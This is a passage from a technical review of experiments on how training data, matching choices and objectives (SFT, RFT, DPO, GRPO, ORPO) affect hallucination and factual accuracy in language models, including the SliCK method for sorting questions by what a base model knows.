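The original papers contain evidence that data can greatly change factuality even when the objective stays the same. In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B to write biographies and measured the percentage of facts that were correct. The original model scored 39.1%. DPO on pairs of the model's own answers, ranked by accuracy, gave 41.6%. When the preferred answers came from the same model with access to retrieved documents, DPO gave only 23.5%. The retrieved documents made the training answers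 more accurate, but Lin and colleagues think they also introduced facts that the model did not know.

FLAME relies on answers generated by the model being trained. In the common comparison, however, Amatya and colleagues reused supervised data from their reproduction with Llama-2-70B, so the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model learned partly from a different model's answers. The test may understate how well FLAME works with data made for the model being trained.

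FactAlign depends on its data in another way. Huang and Chen mix answers labelled for factuality with UltraFeedback, a general collection of preferred and rejected answers. They scored a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model by F1 with a target of 100 claims, after one round of training on each mix:

| | Without factuality data | With factuality data |
|---|---|---|
| Without general data | 61.7 (no KTO training) | 61.3 |
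| With general data | 68.9 | 77.1 |

The factuality data lowered the score by 0.4 points when used alone but raised it by 8.2 points when combined with the general data. Huang and Chen found that without the general data the model overfitted and often repeated itself. Amatya and colleagues left out the general data in their own three-round reproduction and measured a loss of 2.6 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.5). They concluded that FactAlign's gain depends on the data mixture and not on the objective alone.

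FactAlign has one loss that uses labels for whole answers and a second that uses labels for individual sentences. Removing the second loss while keeping both data sets lowered the score from 77.1 to 73.1, so the objective still contributes. This is close to a matched-data ablation, although each score comes from a single run. Removing the general data lowered the score about four times as much.

A comparison in *KnowRL* shows how a data effect can be mistaken for an effect of reinforcement learning. On 300 SimpleQA questions, Ren and colleagues found that one of their 7-billion-parameter models answered 57.7% wrongly after KnowRL and 88.0% after DPO. But the preferred answers for DPO came from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. FactTune, which also uses DPO but takes its preferred answers from the model being trained, produced 59.7% wrong answers. Changing the preference data therefore removed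 most of the 30-point gap between KnowRL and DPO. When they sampled five answers per question with some randomness, KnowRL's lead over FactTune was larger, at 48.3% against 61.7%, so reinforcement learning may still have an advantage.

### On-policy and offline training

Amatya and colleagues conclude that on-policy and offline training perform alike, because neither group of methods clearly beats the base model. SimpleQA hallucination rates average 54% for the three on-policy methods and 14% for the two offline ones, but this gap doesn't show that on-policy training causes more hallucination, because the wrong answers from FactGRPO and FAITH came from supervised training. Similar confounds weaken the conclusion that the two kinds of training perform alike. The data and the reward changed along with the type of training, and poor data can hide the advantage of a better objective.

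The amount of training also differed. FLAME ran for 1,000 steps instead of the intended 500, while FactGRPO ran for 400 instead of about 3,700. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, so they could not measure the variation between seeds.

These comparisons also did not include equivalence tests. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO's alignment step turned 38 wrong answers into right ones and 42 right answers into wrong ones. The net loss is 0.5 points (standard error 1.1), with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 1.7. This rules out a large effect of one short run on one test, but does not establish that on-policy training in general has no advantage.

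Chen and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison in the paper that introduced FactGRPO. They put Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through one stage of supervised training, then applied either DPO or their GRPO variant with prompts from the same set of about 4,000. Average precision over six tests of long answers was nearly the same (67.8% for DPO and 68.1% for GRPO). However, a judge preferred the GRPO model's answers to the base model's 54.4% of the time, and the DPO model's 37.8% of the time.

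On-policy training alone does not explain that 16.6-point gap. The GRPO reward included a term for relevance, while Chen and colleagues had chosen the DPO pairs mainly for factual precision. When they removed the relevance term, GRPO's preference rate fell to 43.5%. The term therefore accounts for 10.9 points of the gap, and everything else that differed, including the use of fresh samples, accounts for the other 5.7. For precision, the result agrees with Amatya and colleagues' conclusion.

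Rewards can also matter more than the choice among on-policy algorithms. Ren and colleagues kept KnowRL's reward fixed and replaced GRPO with three related algorithms, and the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA stayed between 57.7% and 61.3%. When they kept GRPO but changed the reward for a refusal from +1 to −1, the share rose to 78.7%. Because the reward is part of the objective, this shows that the objective can matter a great deal. The experiment doesn't compare on-policy with offline training, since all four algorithms are on-policy.

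On-policy training may still be able to improve recall, even though three methods failed. Yang and colleagues found that it works poorly when the model starts with almost no correct answers, as on SimpleQA, but produces substantial gains on new questions from other sets.

Amatya and colleagues' design is well suited to choosing which complete method to adopt. A team with the same 8-billion-parameter model and a similarly small budget has little reason to expect a large gain from any of the five methods, and good reason to avoid FAITH and FactGRPO for short questions. For this purpose, each method should keep its own data, because a team that adopts a method will normally use its data recipe too.

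### Released models grouped by training pipeline

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared 12 reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They grouped the models by how developers had trained them and compared each with a version that does not reason in this way. The tests were the full SimpleQA set of 4,326 questions and 17,944 questions from TriviaQA. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, differed sharply between groups:

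| Training pipeline | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| RL only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| SFT only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that SFT followed by RL reduces hallucination, while either stage alone increases it. But they measure accuracy, which can fall without an increase in false statements. For example, DeepMath-Zero, an RL-only model, sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of space and gave no answer.

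Differences in training data between the groups could produce the pattern. Developers usually build SFT-only models by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Schulman expected distillation to cause hallucination. Developers train RL-only models with rewards on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and similar fields. An SFT-only model could therefore lose accuracy because of what the larger model's answers contained, and an RL-only model could lose accuracy because its training problems involved little factual recall.

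Even when two models start from the same base model, comparing them may not show whether the training algorithm or the data caused a difference in hallucination. DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained only with RL, and a distilled DeepSeek model, trained only with SFT, both started from Qwen2.5-32B. On TriviaQA, the base model scored 64.1%, the RL model 58.5% and the SFT model 63.0%. The RL model scored 4.5 points lower than the SFT model, but the two also differed in their training data, amount of training and settings.

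The comparison models also differ between the groups. Yao and colleagues compared all three RL-only models with the raw models they were trained from. In the group with both stages, they compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a version already trained to follow instructions, because they could not run the raw model. They compared Qwen3-32B with itself, with its reasoning mode switched off. Both sets of Qwen3-32B answers come from the same trained model, so the 4.0-point gain on TriviaQA measures the effect of reasoning before answering, not the effect of training.

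Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter study would control the training data, the number of updates and the settings, but say they could not afford to train such models. They still conclude that SFT-only and RL-only pipelines are the main causes of hallucination in reasoning models. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the released models trained with both SFT and RL did better on these two tests than their comparison models.

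DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 4.7 points on SimpleQA, but Chen and colleagues found that only 44.7% of R1's claims in long answers were correct, against 55.0% of V3's. Whatever the reason for the difference, these results favour R1 for short factual questions and V3 for long factual answers such as biographies.

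## What "the same data" means when methods use data differently

To give SFT, RFT, DPO and GRPO the same data, researchers first have to decide what counts as the data. A file of questions with true answers contains all the text that SFT trains on, but RFT and GRPO train on text that the model generates, so the four arms can start from the same file and still learn from very different material.

### Levels of matching

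Researchers can match arms at several levels, each of which leaves something free to vary:

| What the arms share | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Questions | the text of the answers, and how often each question changes the model |
| Target answers | whether an arm also sees wrong answers |
| Answer pairs | whether an arm uses the rejected answer at all |
| Correct rollouts | which model produced them, and whether an arm also uses the wrong rollouts |
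| Total rollouts | how an arm uses the wrong ones, and how many passes it makes |
| Training tokens or compute | which questions the tokens come from, and how many distinct answers they contain |

Matching questions is the easiest option, but it gives the arms the same topics without giving them the same information about those topics. For the question about Benedict, SFT receives the words "Hubbard County", while GRPO with a 0-or-1 reward receives only a right-or-wrong score for each rollout.

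Matching target answers works for SFT and for the preferred answers in DPO, but not for RFT or GRPO, which train on the model's own wording. If RFT's target is "Benedict is in Hubbard County, Minnesota" and SFT's is "Hubbard County", the two models may also differ in the length and style of their answers.

Matching at one level can prevent matching at another. Chaudhry compared GRPO with RFT using the same prompts and, on two of three prompt sets, the same 19,200 rollouts, but the number of training tokens (words or parts of words) differed. On easy prompts, RFT trained on 47.2 million tokens and GRPO on 12.4 million, because most of the base model's answers were correct and RFT went over them eight times. On prompts of mixed difficulty, RFT trained on 15.9 million tokens and GRPO on 23.0 million. To match tokens as well, Chaudhry would have had to change the number of passes that had worked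 best for RFT.

The right level of matching depends on the decision. A team choosing between methods for a fixed list of questions should match the questions. A team testing whether wrong answers are useful for training should match the rollouts and vary only whether the model learns from the wrong ones.

### A question the base model never answers correctly

Matching by question works worst for facts the base model does not know. As the Benedict example showed, SFT trains on questions about these facts, while RFT and GRPO skip those questions unless a rollout is correct.

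The size of this difference can be calculated. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that RFT keeps the question after $n$ samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

GRPO needs at least one correct and one wrong rollout in the group, which happens with probability

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose a list contains 1,000 questions and both methods draw five samples for each. In one pass, the expected numbers of questions that change the model are as follows:

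| Chance of a correct answer | Questions on the list | SFT | RFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 500 | 500 | 495 | 456 |
| 1% | 300 | 300 | 15 | 15 |
| 0% | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Half of SFT's training answers are facts that the base model rarely or never produces, compared with about 3% for RFT and GRPO. If the conjecture about unknown facts is right, this difference alone would make the SFT model hallucinate more than the others, even though all three arms used the same questions.

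With more samples, more questions produce at least one correct answer. If the probabilities stayed fixed for 15 passes, about 159 of the 300 questions in the middle row would do so. This can matter a great deal for factual recall, since Yang and colleagues found that questions with no correct answer in 128 samples could alone supply about 83% of GRPO's gain.

Drawing more samples sharply reduces the number of prompts with no correct answer. In Chaudhry's mixed set, 20 of the 34 hard prompts had no correct answer in eight samples. With 192 samples per prompt, only five prompts in the whole set of 100 had none.

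The checker also affects which questions remain in the training data. An early version of Chaudhry's checker accepted answers only in one exact format. It labelled 2,843 problems hard, but the model had answered 678 of them, almost a quarter, correctly in another format. A strict checker for factual questions could reject "Hubbard County, MN" and make RFT drop a fact that the model knows. Researchers can detect such errors by recording which questions changed the model in each arm, and how often.

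### Does the filter belong to the algorithm?

One view is that RFT and GRPO skip unanswerable questions as part of how they work, so they should get credit for the benefit. GRPO's filter follows from its advantage formula, so any team that runs GRPO gets it automatically. A list prepared in advance cannot fully reproduce the filter, because it changes as the model learns. In Chaudhry's runs on mixed prompts, 26–29% of groups had identical rewards during the first 25 steps, but by the final 25 steps this share had grown to 61–70%. The filter is also part of the objective, because it depends on the reward. For example, KnowRL's reward for refusals can make GRPO train on an unknown question instead of skipping it.

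The opposing view is that SFT can use the same filter. A developer can sample answers from the base model, delete the questions it never gets right and run SFT on the rest. If this removes the gap between SFT and GRPO, then the choice of examples caused the gap, and developers who concluded that "reinforcement learning reduces hallucination" would adopt a method they do not need.

Both views are correct, but they concern different effects. The filter is a mediator, not a confounder, because choosing GRPO causes the filtering, which may cause the lower hallucination rate. The total effect of choosing GRPO over SFT for a given list of questions includes the filter's effect, while the direct effect excludes it. An experiment with only an SFT arm and a GRPO arm measures the total effect and cannot show how much of it comes from the filter.

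An extra arm can. It runs SFT on the true answers, but only to the questions that RFT kept. In the invented example with 50% Unknown questions, SFT had a hallucination rate of 28% and RL 19%. Suppose that the RL arm used GRPO and that an RFT arm reached 20%. If the extra arm reaches 21%, the filter explains most of the 9-point gap, and if it reaches 27%, the filter explains little:

| Comparison | What differs | Extra arm at 21% | Extra arm at 27% |
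|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all questions, minus SFT on kept questions | which questions the model trains on | 7 points | 1 point |
| SFT on kept questions, minus RFT | who wrote the answers | 1 point | 7 points |
| RFT, minus GRPO | use of wrong answers, freshness of samples | 1 point | 1 point |

The extra arm trains on fewer questions than the full SFT arm, which could itself change the hallucination rate. To check this, researchers can train another SFT arm on a random subset of the same size, with the original share of Unknown questions. They should also repeat each question as often as RFT does. If RFT resamples between rounds, its list of kept questions changes, and the extra arm should use the updated list in each round.

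Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on images in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, training models to name the object in a picture or locate a described object. They sampled eight answers to each training example and called it easy if all eight were correct, hard if none was, and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT on the true labels with all examples, with only the medium ones, and with the easy and medium ones. The last version matches the extra arm, because RFT keeps any example with at least one correct sample.

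| Average accuracy on four tests unlike the training data | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, all examples | 56.5% | 57.6% |
| GRPO, all examples | 58.3% | 59.5% |
| SFT, medium only | 59.0% | 60.4% |
| SFT, easy and medium | 59.4% | 61.1% |

(The paper gives 62.1% for the last figure, but the four scores behind it average 61.1%.)

Without the hard examples, SFT went from trailing GRPO to outperforming it. Even when Lu and colleagues put back only enough hard examples to make up 5% of the training data, the larger model's accuracy on artistic versions of the pictures fell by 3.7 points. On ordinary pictures like those in training, however, SFT on all examples was the most accurate, at 93.7%, compared with 91.4% for SFT on easy and medium examples.

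The conjecture about unknown facts would predict this pattern, but failing to name an object differs from lacking a fact in memory, and accuracy on unusual pictures doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates. Filtered SFT also leads GRPO by only one or two points, with a single reported score per model.

### GRPO against RFT on the same prompts

Chaudhry tested whether better-chosen prompts would let RFT catch up with GRPO. The task was to follow a chain of instructions about a range of integers, such as keeping the even numbers, squaring them and reporting the median. The base model had 4 billion parameters, and each arm had three training runs with different seeds. The three prompt sets were an easy set, a mixed set, and a curated set of the 73 prompts from the mixed set that the base model had answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts.

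| Prompt set | Rollouts, RFT | Rollouts, GRPO | Accuracy, RFT | Accuracy, GRPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19,200 | 19,200 | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed | 19,200 | 19,200 | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| Curated | 14,016 | 19,200 | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

GRPO had more rollouts than RFT on the curated prompts, but its lead was nearly as large on the sets where both had the same number. GRPO's models also wrote longer answers and more often hit the length limit, which counted as an error. If Chaudhry had marked every unfinished RFT answer correct and every unfinished GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points.

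The base model scored 67.3%, so RFT barely improved on it. One reason may be the mix of samples that RFT kept. On the mixed prompts, it kept every correct sample, but only 595 of the 7,961 (7.5%) came from hard prompts, which were a third of the prompts. GRPO sampled eight answers every time it drew a prompt, whatever the difficulty, and 85% of its improvement over the base model on this set came from hard test problems. The two methods therefore gave hard prompts different weight even though their prompts and rollouts were matched. Chaudhry notes that a cap on samples per prompt might narrow the gap, but did not test one.

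Chaudhry predicted before training that curation would recover most of GRPO's advantage, but RFT scored 2.7 points lower when trained on the curated prompts than on the mixed ones. This is consistent with the image experiment, where Lu and colleagues improved SFT by removing true labels that the model could not produce. RFT never trains on such labels, so curation had little harmful data to remove. An SFT arm trained on true answers would have tested the filter more directly.

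RFT also trained on older samples than GRPO did. All of RFT's samples came from the base model, whereas GRPO drew new ones from the current model at each of 300 steps. Chaudhry added an iterated version of RFT, which sampled from the latest model in each of three rounds. Iterated RFT recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points on the curated prompts, or about 30%. This share is uncertain because evaluating the same model on a different machine changed its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The remaining 7.7 points reflect the combined effect of several differences, including GRPO's use of wrong answers, its more frequent resampling and its higher learning rate.

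### SFT with as many rollouts as RL

Hou and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, since their SFT models, trained on mathematics, caught up with RL on 12 tests of other kinds of reasoning. They matched SFT's data to RL's in four ways:

| What SFT matched | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Problems, with one correct solution each | about 15,000 |
| Only problems that RL had solved at least once | about 10,000 |
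| The number of correct rollouts for each problem | about 39,600 |
| The total number of rollouts for each problem | about 138,300 |

The second row has about a third fewer examples than the first, yet performance on the other kinds of reasoning is better. This is again the effect a filter would have. Hou and colleagues suggest that training on problems RL had not solved can harm generalisation.

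The result also depends on which model wrote the solutions. Hou and colleagues used either Qwen3-14B, a larger model, or the model that RL had already trained. The average scores on the 12 tests were:

| Source of the solutions | One correct solution per problem | As many rollouts as RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |

RL scored 43.8. SFT matched that score only when trained on solutions from the RL-trained model. With the same number of solutions from Qwen3-14B, SFT scored 7.1 points below RL. More rollouts added 5.0 points when they came from the RL-trained model and 1.8 points when they came from Qwen3-14B.

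The experiment therefore shows that the SFT loss can produce a model that generalises as well as one trained with RL. It does not show that SFT could have done so without RL, because the training solutions came from the RL arm. Some of the RL objective's effect may have reached the SFT model through that data. Hou and colleagues prefer not to call their method distillation, since they filtered the solutions and tested on subjects outside mathematics, but the SFT arm still depended on the RL arm for its data.

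Computation does not explain the improvement. Three passes over the 39,600 correct solutions took nearly as much training as one pass over all 138,300 rollouts, but the model did worse on the other kinds of reasoning. An experiment that matches only tokens or compute could therefore disadvantage SFT by giving it fewer distinct answers.

An experiment on factual questions could not copy the last step in this matching. Most of the wrong solutions that Hou and colleagues added contained useful work. One judge model rated the intermediate steps as correct or mostly correct in 91% of a sample, and another did so in 82%. A wrong answer to a short factual question has no intermediate steps, so SFT on "Louisiana" would only teach the model a falsehood about Benedict.

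### Why the two results differ

Chaudhry's RFT trained on samples from the base model, while Hou and colleagues' most successful SFT trained on samples from a finished RL model. This may be the main reason that RFT stayed behind RL and SFT caught up. The partial success of iterated RFT is consistent with this explanation, as are two earlier studies that Chaudhry cites, by Xiong and colleagues and by Samineni and colleagues (both 2025), in which filtered fine-tuning on samples from the current model performed about as well as GRPO. Testing the explanation would require adding two arms to Chaudhry's experiment, one that runs SFT on the finished GRPO model's correct answers and one that resamples for RFT at every step.

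The amount of data differed too. Chaudhry used at most 100 prompts, while Hou and colleagues started with more than 17,000. RFT trained several times on the same samples from Chaudhry's few prompts, so its training data was less varied.

The two experiments also measured different gaps. Chaudhry's gap of 8 to 11 points is on new problems of the kind used in training. On longer problems, 20–55% of GRPO's answers hit the length limit, so Chaudhry drew no conclusion about generalisation. By contrast, Hou and colleagues found that SFT with one solution per problem already did about as well as RL on mathematics, and that the gap appeared only on other subjects. They trained each model once, so their standard errors of about 0.4 points cover only the choice of test questions.

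Neither experiment measured hallucination, and the filter affects reasoning and recall differently. A model can learn to solve hard counting problems by practising easier ones, so problems that RFT or GRPO skip at first can become useful later. But a model can't learn which county Benedict is in by practising on other towns. If the fact is missing from its memory, RFT and GRPO will keep skipping the question, so they will expose the model to fewer unknown facts than SFT does throughout training.

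### The same answer pairs for SFT, DPO and ORPO

Methods that learn from fixed answers are easier to match. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) gave three methods the same 100,000 pairs of code completions. Each completion fills a gap in the middle of a program, as autocomplete does in a code editor. In each pair, the preferred completion is what the developer wrote, and the rejected one comes from a stronger model and contains an invented method, parameter, variable or import.

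SFT trained on the preferred answers alone, while DPO used both. The third method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), adds a penalty for favouring the rejected answer to the ordinary SFT loss. Erfanian and colleagues tested the models on Delulu, a set of 1,950 gaps that tend to provoke such inventions:

| Exact matches with the developer's code | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
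|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.9% | 42.9% |
| SFT | 58.7% | 61.7% |
| DPO | 13.3% | 24.2% |
| ORPO | 59.7% | 62.4% |

DPO did far worse than the other methods and worse than no training. ORPO and SFT were within a point of each other, so the rejected answers added little once the model had the preferred ones. Exact match also counts correct code as a failure if it is written differently from the reference answer, so these figures are not hallucination rates.

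Erfanian and colleagues attribute DPO's failure mainly to models that keep writing past the end of the gap. The DPO formula makes this plausible. The probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so $g(y)$ is a sum over tokens. If two completions differ in one name, every token before that name contributes equally to $g(y_c)$ and $g(y_r)$ and cancels out. The marker that ends the completion appears in both, so DPO raises its probability after the right code and lowers it after the wrong code, while SFT only raises it. ORPO includes the SFT loss, so it teaches the model directly where to stop.

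But overrunning the gap explains only a small part of the difference on Delulu. When Erfanian and colleagues cut each completion to the same number of lines as the developer's code, the larger DPO model rose only from 24.2% to 25.8%, still 36 points below SFT. Some of the remaining errors could be extra text on the same line, which this cut does not remove. Others must have another cause, possibly the training settings.

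### Unequal tuning

Erfanian and colleagues list one set of training settings and report no separate tuning for DPO. They completed four preference-training runs, just enough for DPO and ORPO at two model sizes. A learning rate that suits SFT may be too high for DPO, whose loss can keep falling while both answers become less likely. A DPO score far below the base model's could therefore come from poor tuning, so it is weak evidence against DPO as an objective, even though the experiment matched the answer pairs exactly.

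Chaudhry deliberately tuned RFT more than GRPO. RFT had 27 tuning runs, which covered three learning rates and three training lengths on each prompt set. GRPO had none and used a recipe that Bauer and colleagues (2026) had published for the same task. RFT still lost, so poor tuning of RFT is unlikely to explain the gap. If RFT had won, the result would have been hard to interpret, because GRPO might have improved with tuning.

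GRPO's settings were borrowed from earlier work on the same kind of problem, so GRPO was not necessarily untuned. RFT's search was also imprecise, because Chaudhry chose settings by their accuracy on only 100 validation problems. All the scores lay between 57% and 67%, and the standard error of a score near 65% is about 4.8 points, so the choice may partly reflect luck. The selected settings also differed between prompt sets, so comparisons of RFT on different prompts partly reflect different learning rates or numbers of passes.

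Two methods given the same number of tuning runs can still use different amounts of compute time. On the mixed prompts, one GRPO run took about nine hours on a single processor and one RFT run took less than three, so a team with fixed compute time could try about three times as many settings for RFT. The score used to choose settings also matters in a hallucination experiment. Picking the settings with the highest accuracy may favour models that guess more often, and wrong guesses raise the hallucination rate.

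## Sorting questions by what the base model knows

Every design described so far requires researchers to know which questions the base model can answer. They use this information to build training sets with 10% or 50% Unknown questions, or an SFT arm that skips the questions RFT would skip. Researchers can't read a list of known facts from a model's weights, so they estimate its knowledge from the answers it gives before training. Gekhman and colleagues developed a procedure for this called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which several later studies have adopted or adapted.

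### Ten prompts and 170 answers

SliCK tests each question with 4-shot prompts, which put four solved examples before the question. PaLM 2-S needed the examples because it had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. The examples ask for the same kind of fact as the question. For instance, before "What kind of work does Ron Konopka do?", the prompt gives the occupations of four other people.

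Different examples can lead to different answers, so SliCK draws ten random sets of four. With each set, the model gives one greedy answer, always choosing the most likely next word, and 16 sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5. (Temperature controls randomness. At 1 the model samples from its own probabilities, and lower values favour likely words more strongly.) A program checks whether each answer exactly matches the true one, and the results determine the category:

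| Category | Correct greedy answers | Correct sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all 10 | any number | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | 1 to 9 | any number | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | none | at least 1 of 160 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
| Unknown | none | none | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

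For Toledo District, the greedy answer was Punta Gorda with some sets of examples and Belmopan with others.

The top three categories make up the Known questions, so one correct answer in 170 is enough to make a question Known. Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model that sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with the fact, but the model could also have guessed. Only 5% of their questions about which country something is in were Unknown, compared with 53% of questions about where someone was born. The model may know more about countries, but there are also fewer countries than birthplaces to guess from.

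A random sample of Unknown questions would therefore contain many questions about birthplaces and few about countries, while a sample of HighlyKnown questions would have the opposite mix. Gekhman and colleagues gave every training set the same number of questions of each type so that question type would not distort comparisons between categories. The smallest category of each type limited that number, so each training set contained 6,142 of the 81,700 questions.

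The procedure takes 170 inference steps per question, and more than 15 million for the whole data set. Researchers who only need to separate Known from Unknown can stop at the first correct answer, but an Unknown question still takes all 170. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) used a smaller version, with eight samples per question, to sort 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia for each of five models. They called a fact known if at least 75% of the samples were correct, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise. When a single sampled answer was wrong, the fact was unknown 91–97% of the time, although calling every fact unknown would already have been right 71–88% of the time. They suggest drawing one sample for every question and more only where the model seems to know something, which cuts compute by a factor of two or three for the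 most compute-intensive models.

Another option that takes little compute is to show the model the true answer and ask whether it is correct. P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the probability the model assigns to "True". Gekhman and colleagues compared it with SliCK on test questions about people and places that did not appear in the training data. If the base model lacked a fact, the fine-tuned model should still get the question wrong. When both methods labelled the same share of questions Unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered far more of the questions P(True) had labelled Unknown than of those SliCK had. SliCK did worse with fewer than ten prompts. Gekhman and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, but it suggests that the extra sampling improves the labels.

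### Why test questions need sorting too

Sorting the training questions shows how many unfamiliar facts each arm receives, and sorting the test questions shows what kind of error each arm makes. A wrong answer to a Known question means the model failed to use a fact it had some access to before training. A model that always answers Unknown questions will almost always be wrong, and it can avoid these errors only by declining.

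Suppose a test has 670 Known and 330 Unknown questions. The first arm gets 200 Known questions wrong, declines 100 Unknown questions, and gets the other 230 wrong. The second gets only 100 Known questions wrong but declines none of the Unknown ones and gets all 330 wrong. Both arms have 430 wrong answers, a hallucination rate of 43%, even though the first got twice as many Known questions wrong. Reporting results separately for each stratum, or group of questions with the same level of base-model knowledge, would reveal this difference.

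Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, sorted both training and test questions and kept only the two extreme categories. They trained on HighlyKnown and Unknown questions and measured forgetting on a separate set of HighlyKnown ones. This let them reproduce the harm from unknown facts on newer Qwen and Llama models. Dropping the middle categories sharpens the contrast, but it also removes the questions for which the choice of training data can help most.

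### Training on one category at a time

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets drawn from a single category, and on one set with the categories in their natural proportions. They tested each model on all four strata at two points: at early stopping, the checkpoint with the best development score, which came after 5 to 10 epochs, and at convergence, after 50 epochs, when the model answered every training question correctly. Each cell gives accuracy in percent at early stopping and then at convergence:

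| Training set | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 | 0.6 → 0.7 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 17.2 | 0.4 → 2.2 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 | 0.6 → 3.2 |
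| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 14.1 → 14.8 | 1.8 → 2.5 |

Training on MaybeKnown questions gave the best overall result, 3.1 points ahead of training on HighlyKnown ones at early stopping. Most of that lead, about 2.5 points, comes from MaybeKnown test questions. Training on facts the model recalls unreliably seems to help it recall other such facts, while training on facts it always recalls does not. The natural mix did about as well as the MaybeKnown set at early stopping but had lost 1.7 points by convergence.

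The overall accuracy of the model trained on Unknown questions fell by 11.7 points between early stopping and convergence. Its accuracy on HighlyKnown questions, which the base model had answered correctly with all ten prompts, fell by 39.8 points. Overall accuracy understates this loss because the model improved slightly on WeaklyKnown and Unknown questions and got many questions wrong at both stages.

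Training on WeaklyKnown data also reduced accuracy on HighlyKnown questions, to 73.5% after 50 epochs, although SliCK counts all of those training examples as Known. Two data mixes with the same share of Unknown questions can therefore carry different risks if one has more WeaklyKnown questions.

The mix of categories also matters when comparing SFT with GRPO, because GRPO learns mostly from questions the model sometimes gets right. Many of these will be MaybeKnown, the category that worked best for SFT. An SFT arm trained only on MaybeKnown questions would help show whether an advantage for GRPO comes from its objective or from the questions it mostly learns from.

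The experiment used one base model, and its significance tests account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. A 3-point lead could therefore change with another seed, but a 40-point loss is much less likely to be due to chance.

### What an Unknown label can miss

If the model gives the correct answer with probability $p$ each time, and the samples are independent, the chance that it never appears in 160 samples is

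$$(1-p)^{160}.$$

For $p = 1\%$ this is about 20%, so SliCK would label about one in five such facts Unknown if it relied on the sampled answers alone. For $p = 0.1\%$ it is 85%. Reducing the 20% to 5% would take about 300 samples.

SliCK's samples are not fully independent, because each group of 16 shares a prompt. Suppose one prompt in ten makes the correct answer 10% likely and the other nine make it impossible. The average probability is still 1%, but the chance of never sampling the correct answer across ten random prompts, with 16 samples each, rises to about 43%. Drawing more samples from the same prompts would help less than adding prompts.

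The low temperature also makes rare answers even less likely to appear. If the model gives a correct one-word answer 1% of the time at a temperature of 1, and a single wrong answer the other 99%, the correct answer appears only about once in 10,000 samples at 0.5. If GRPO draws its rollouts at a higher temperature, some questions labelled Unknown will produce correct rollouts and contribute to training. Yang and colleagues avoided this mismatch by drawing their 128 samples per question with the same settings as their rollouts. Reinforcement learning still led to correct answers on 6–13% of the failed test questions whose correct answers had never appeared in those samples.

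Gekhman and colleagues estimate that at most 3% of their Unknown labels were wrong, because no fine-tuned model answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. This suggests that SFT can bring out few of the facts labeled Unknown, but it does not rule out that the model stores others that SFT fails to make it recall.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, and for 56% of the questions every sample was wrong. They then trained a simple classifier that used the model's internal activations to judge answers. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the true answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

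Whether a model can retrieve a fact also depends on the question. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that can say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which band first played at that club. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model answers four differently worded questions correctly more than half the time. By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first. SliCK requires only one correct answer, so it can classify a fact as Known when Calderon and colleagues would not.

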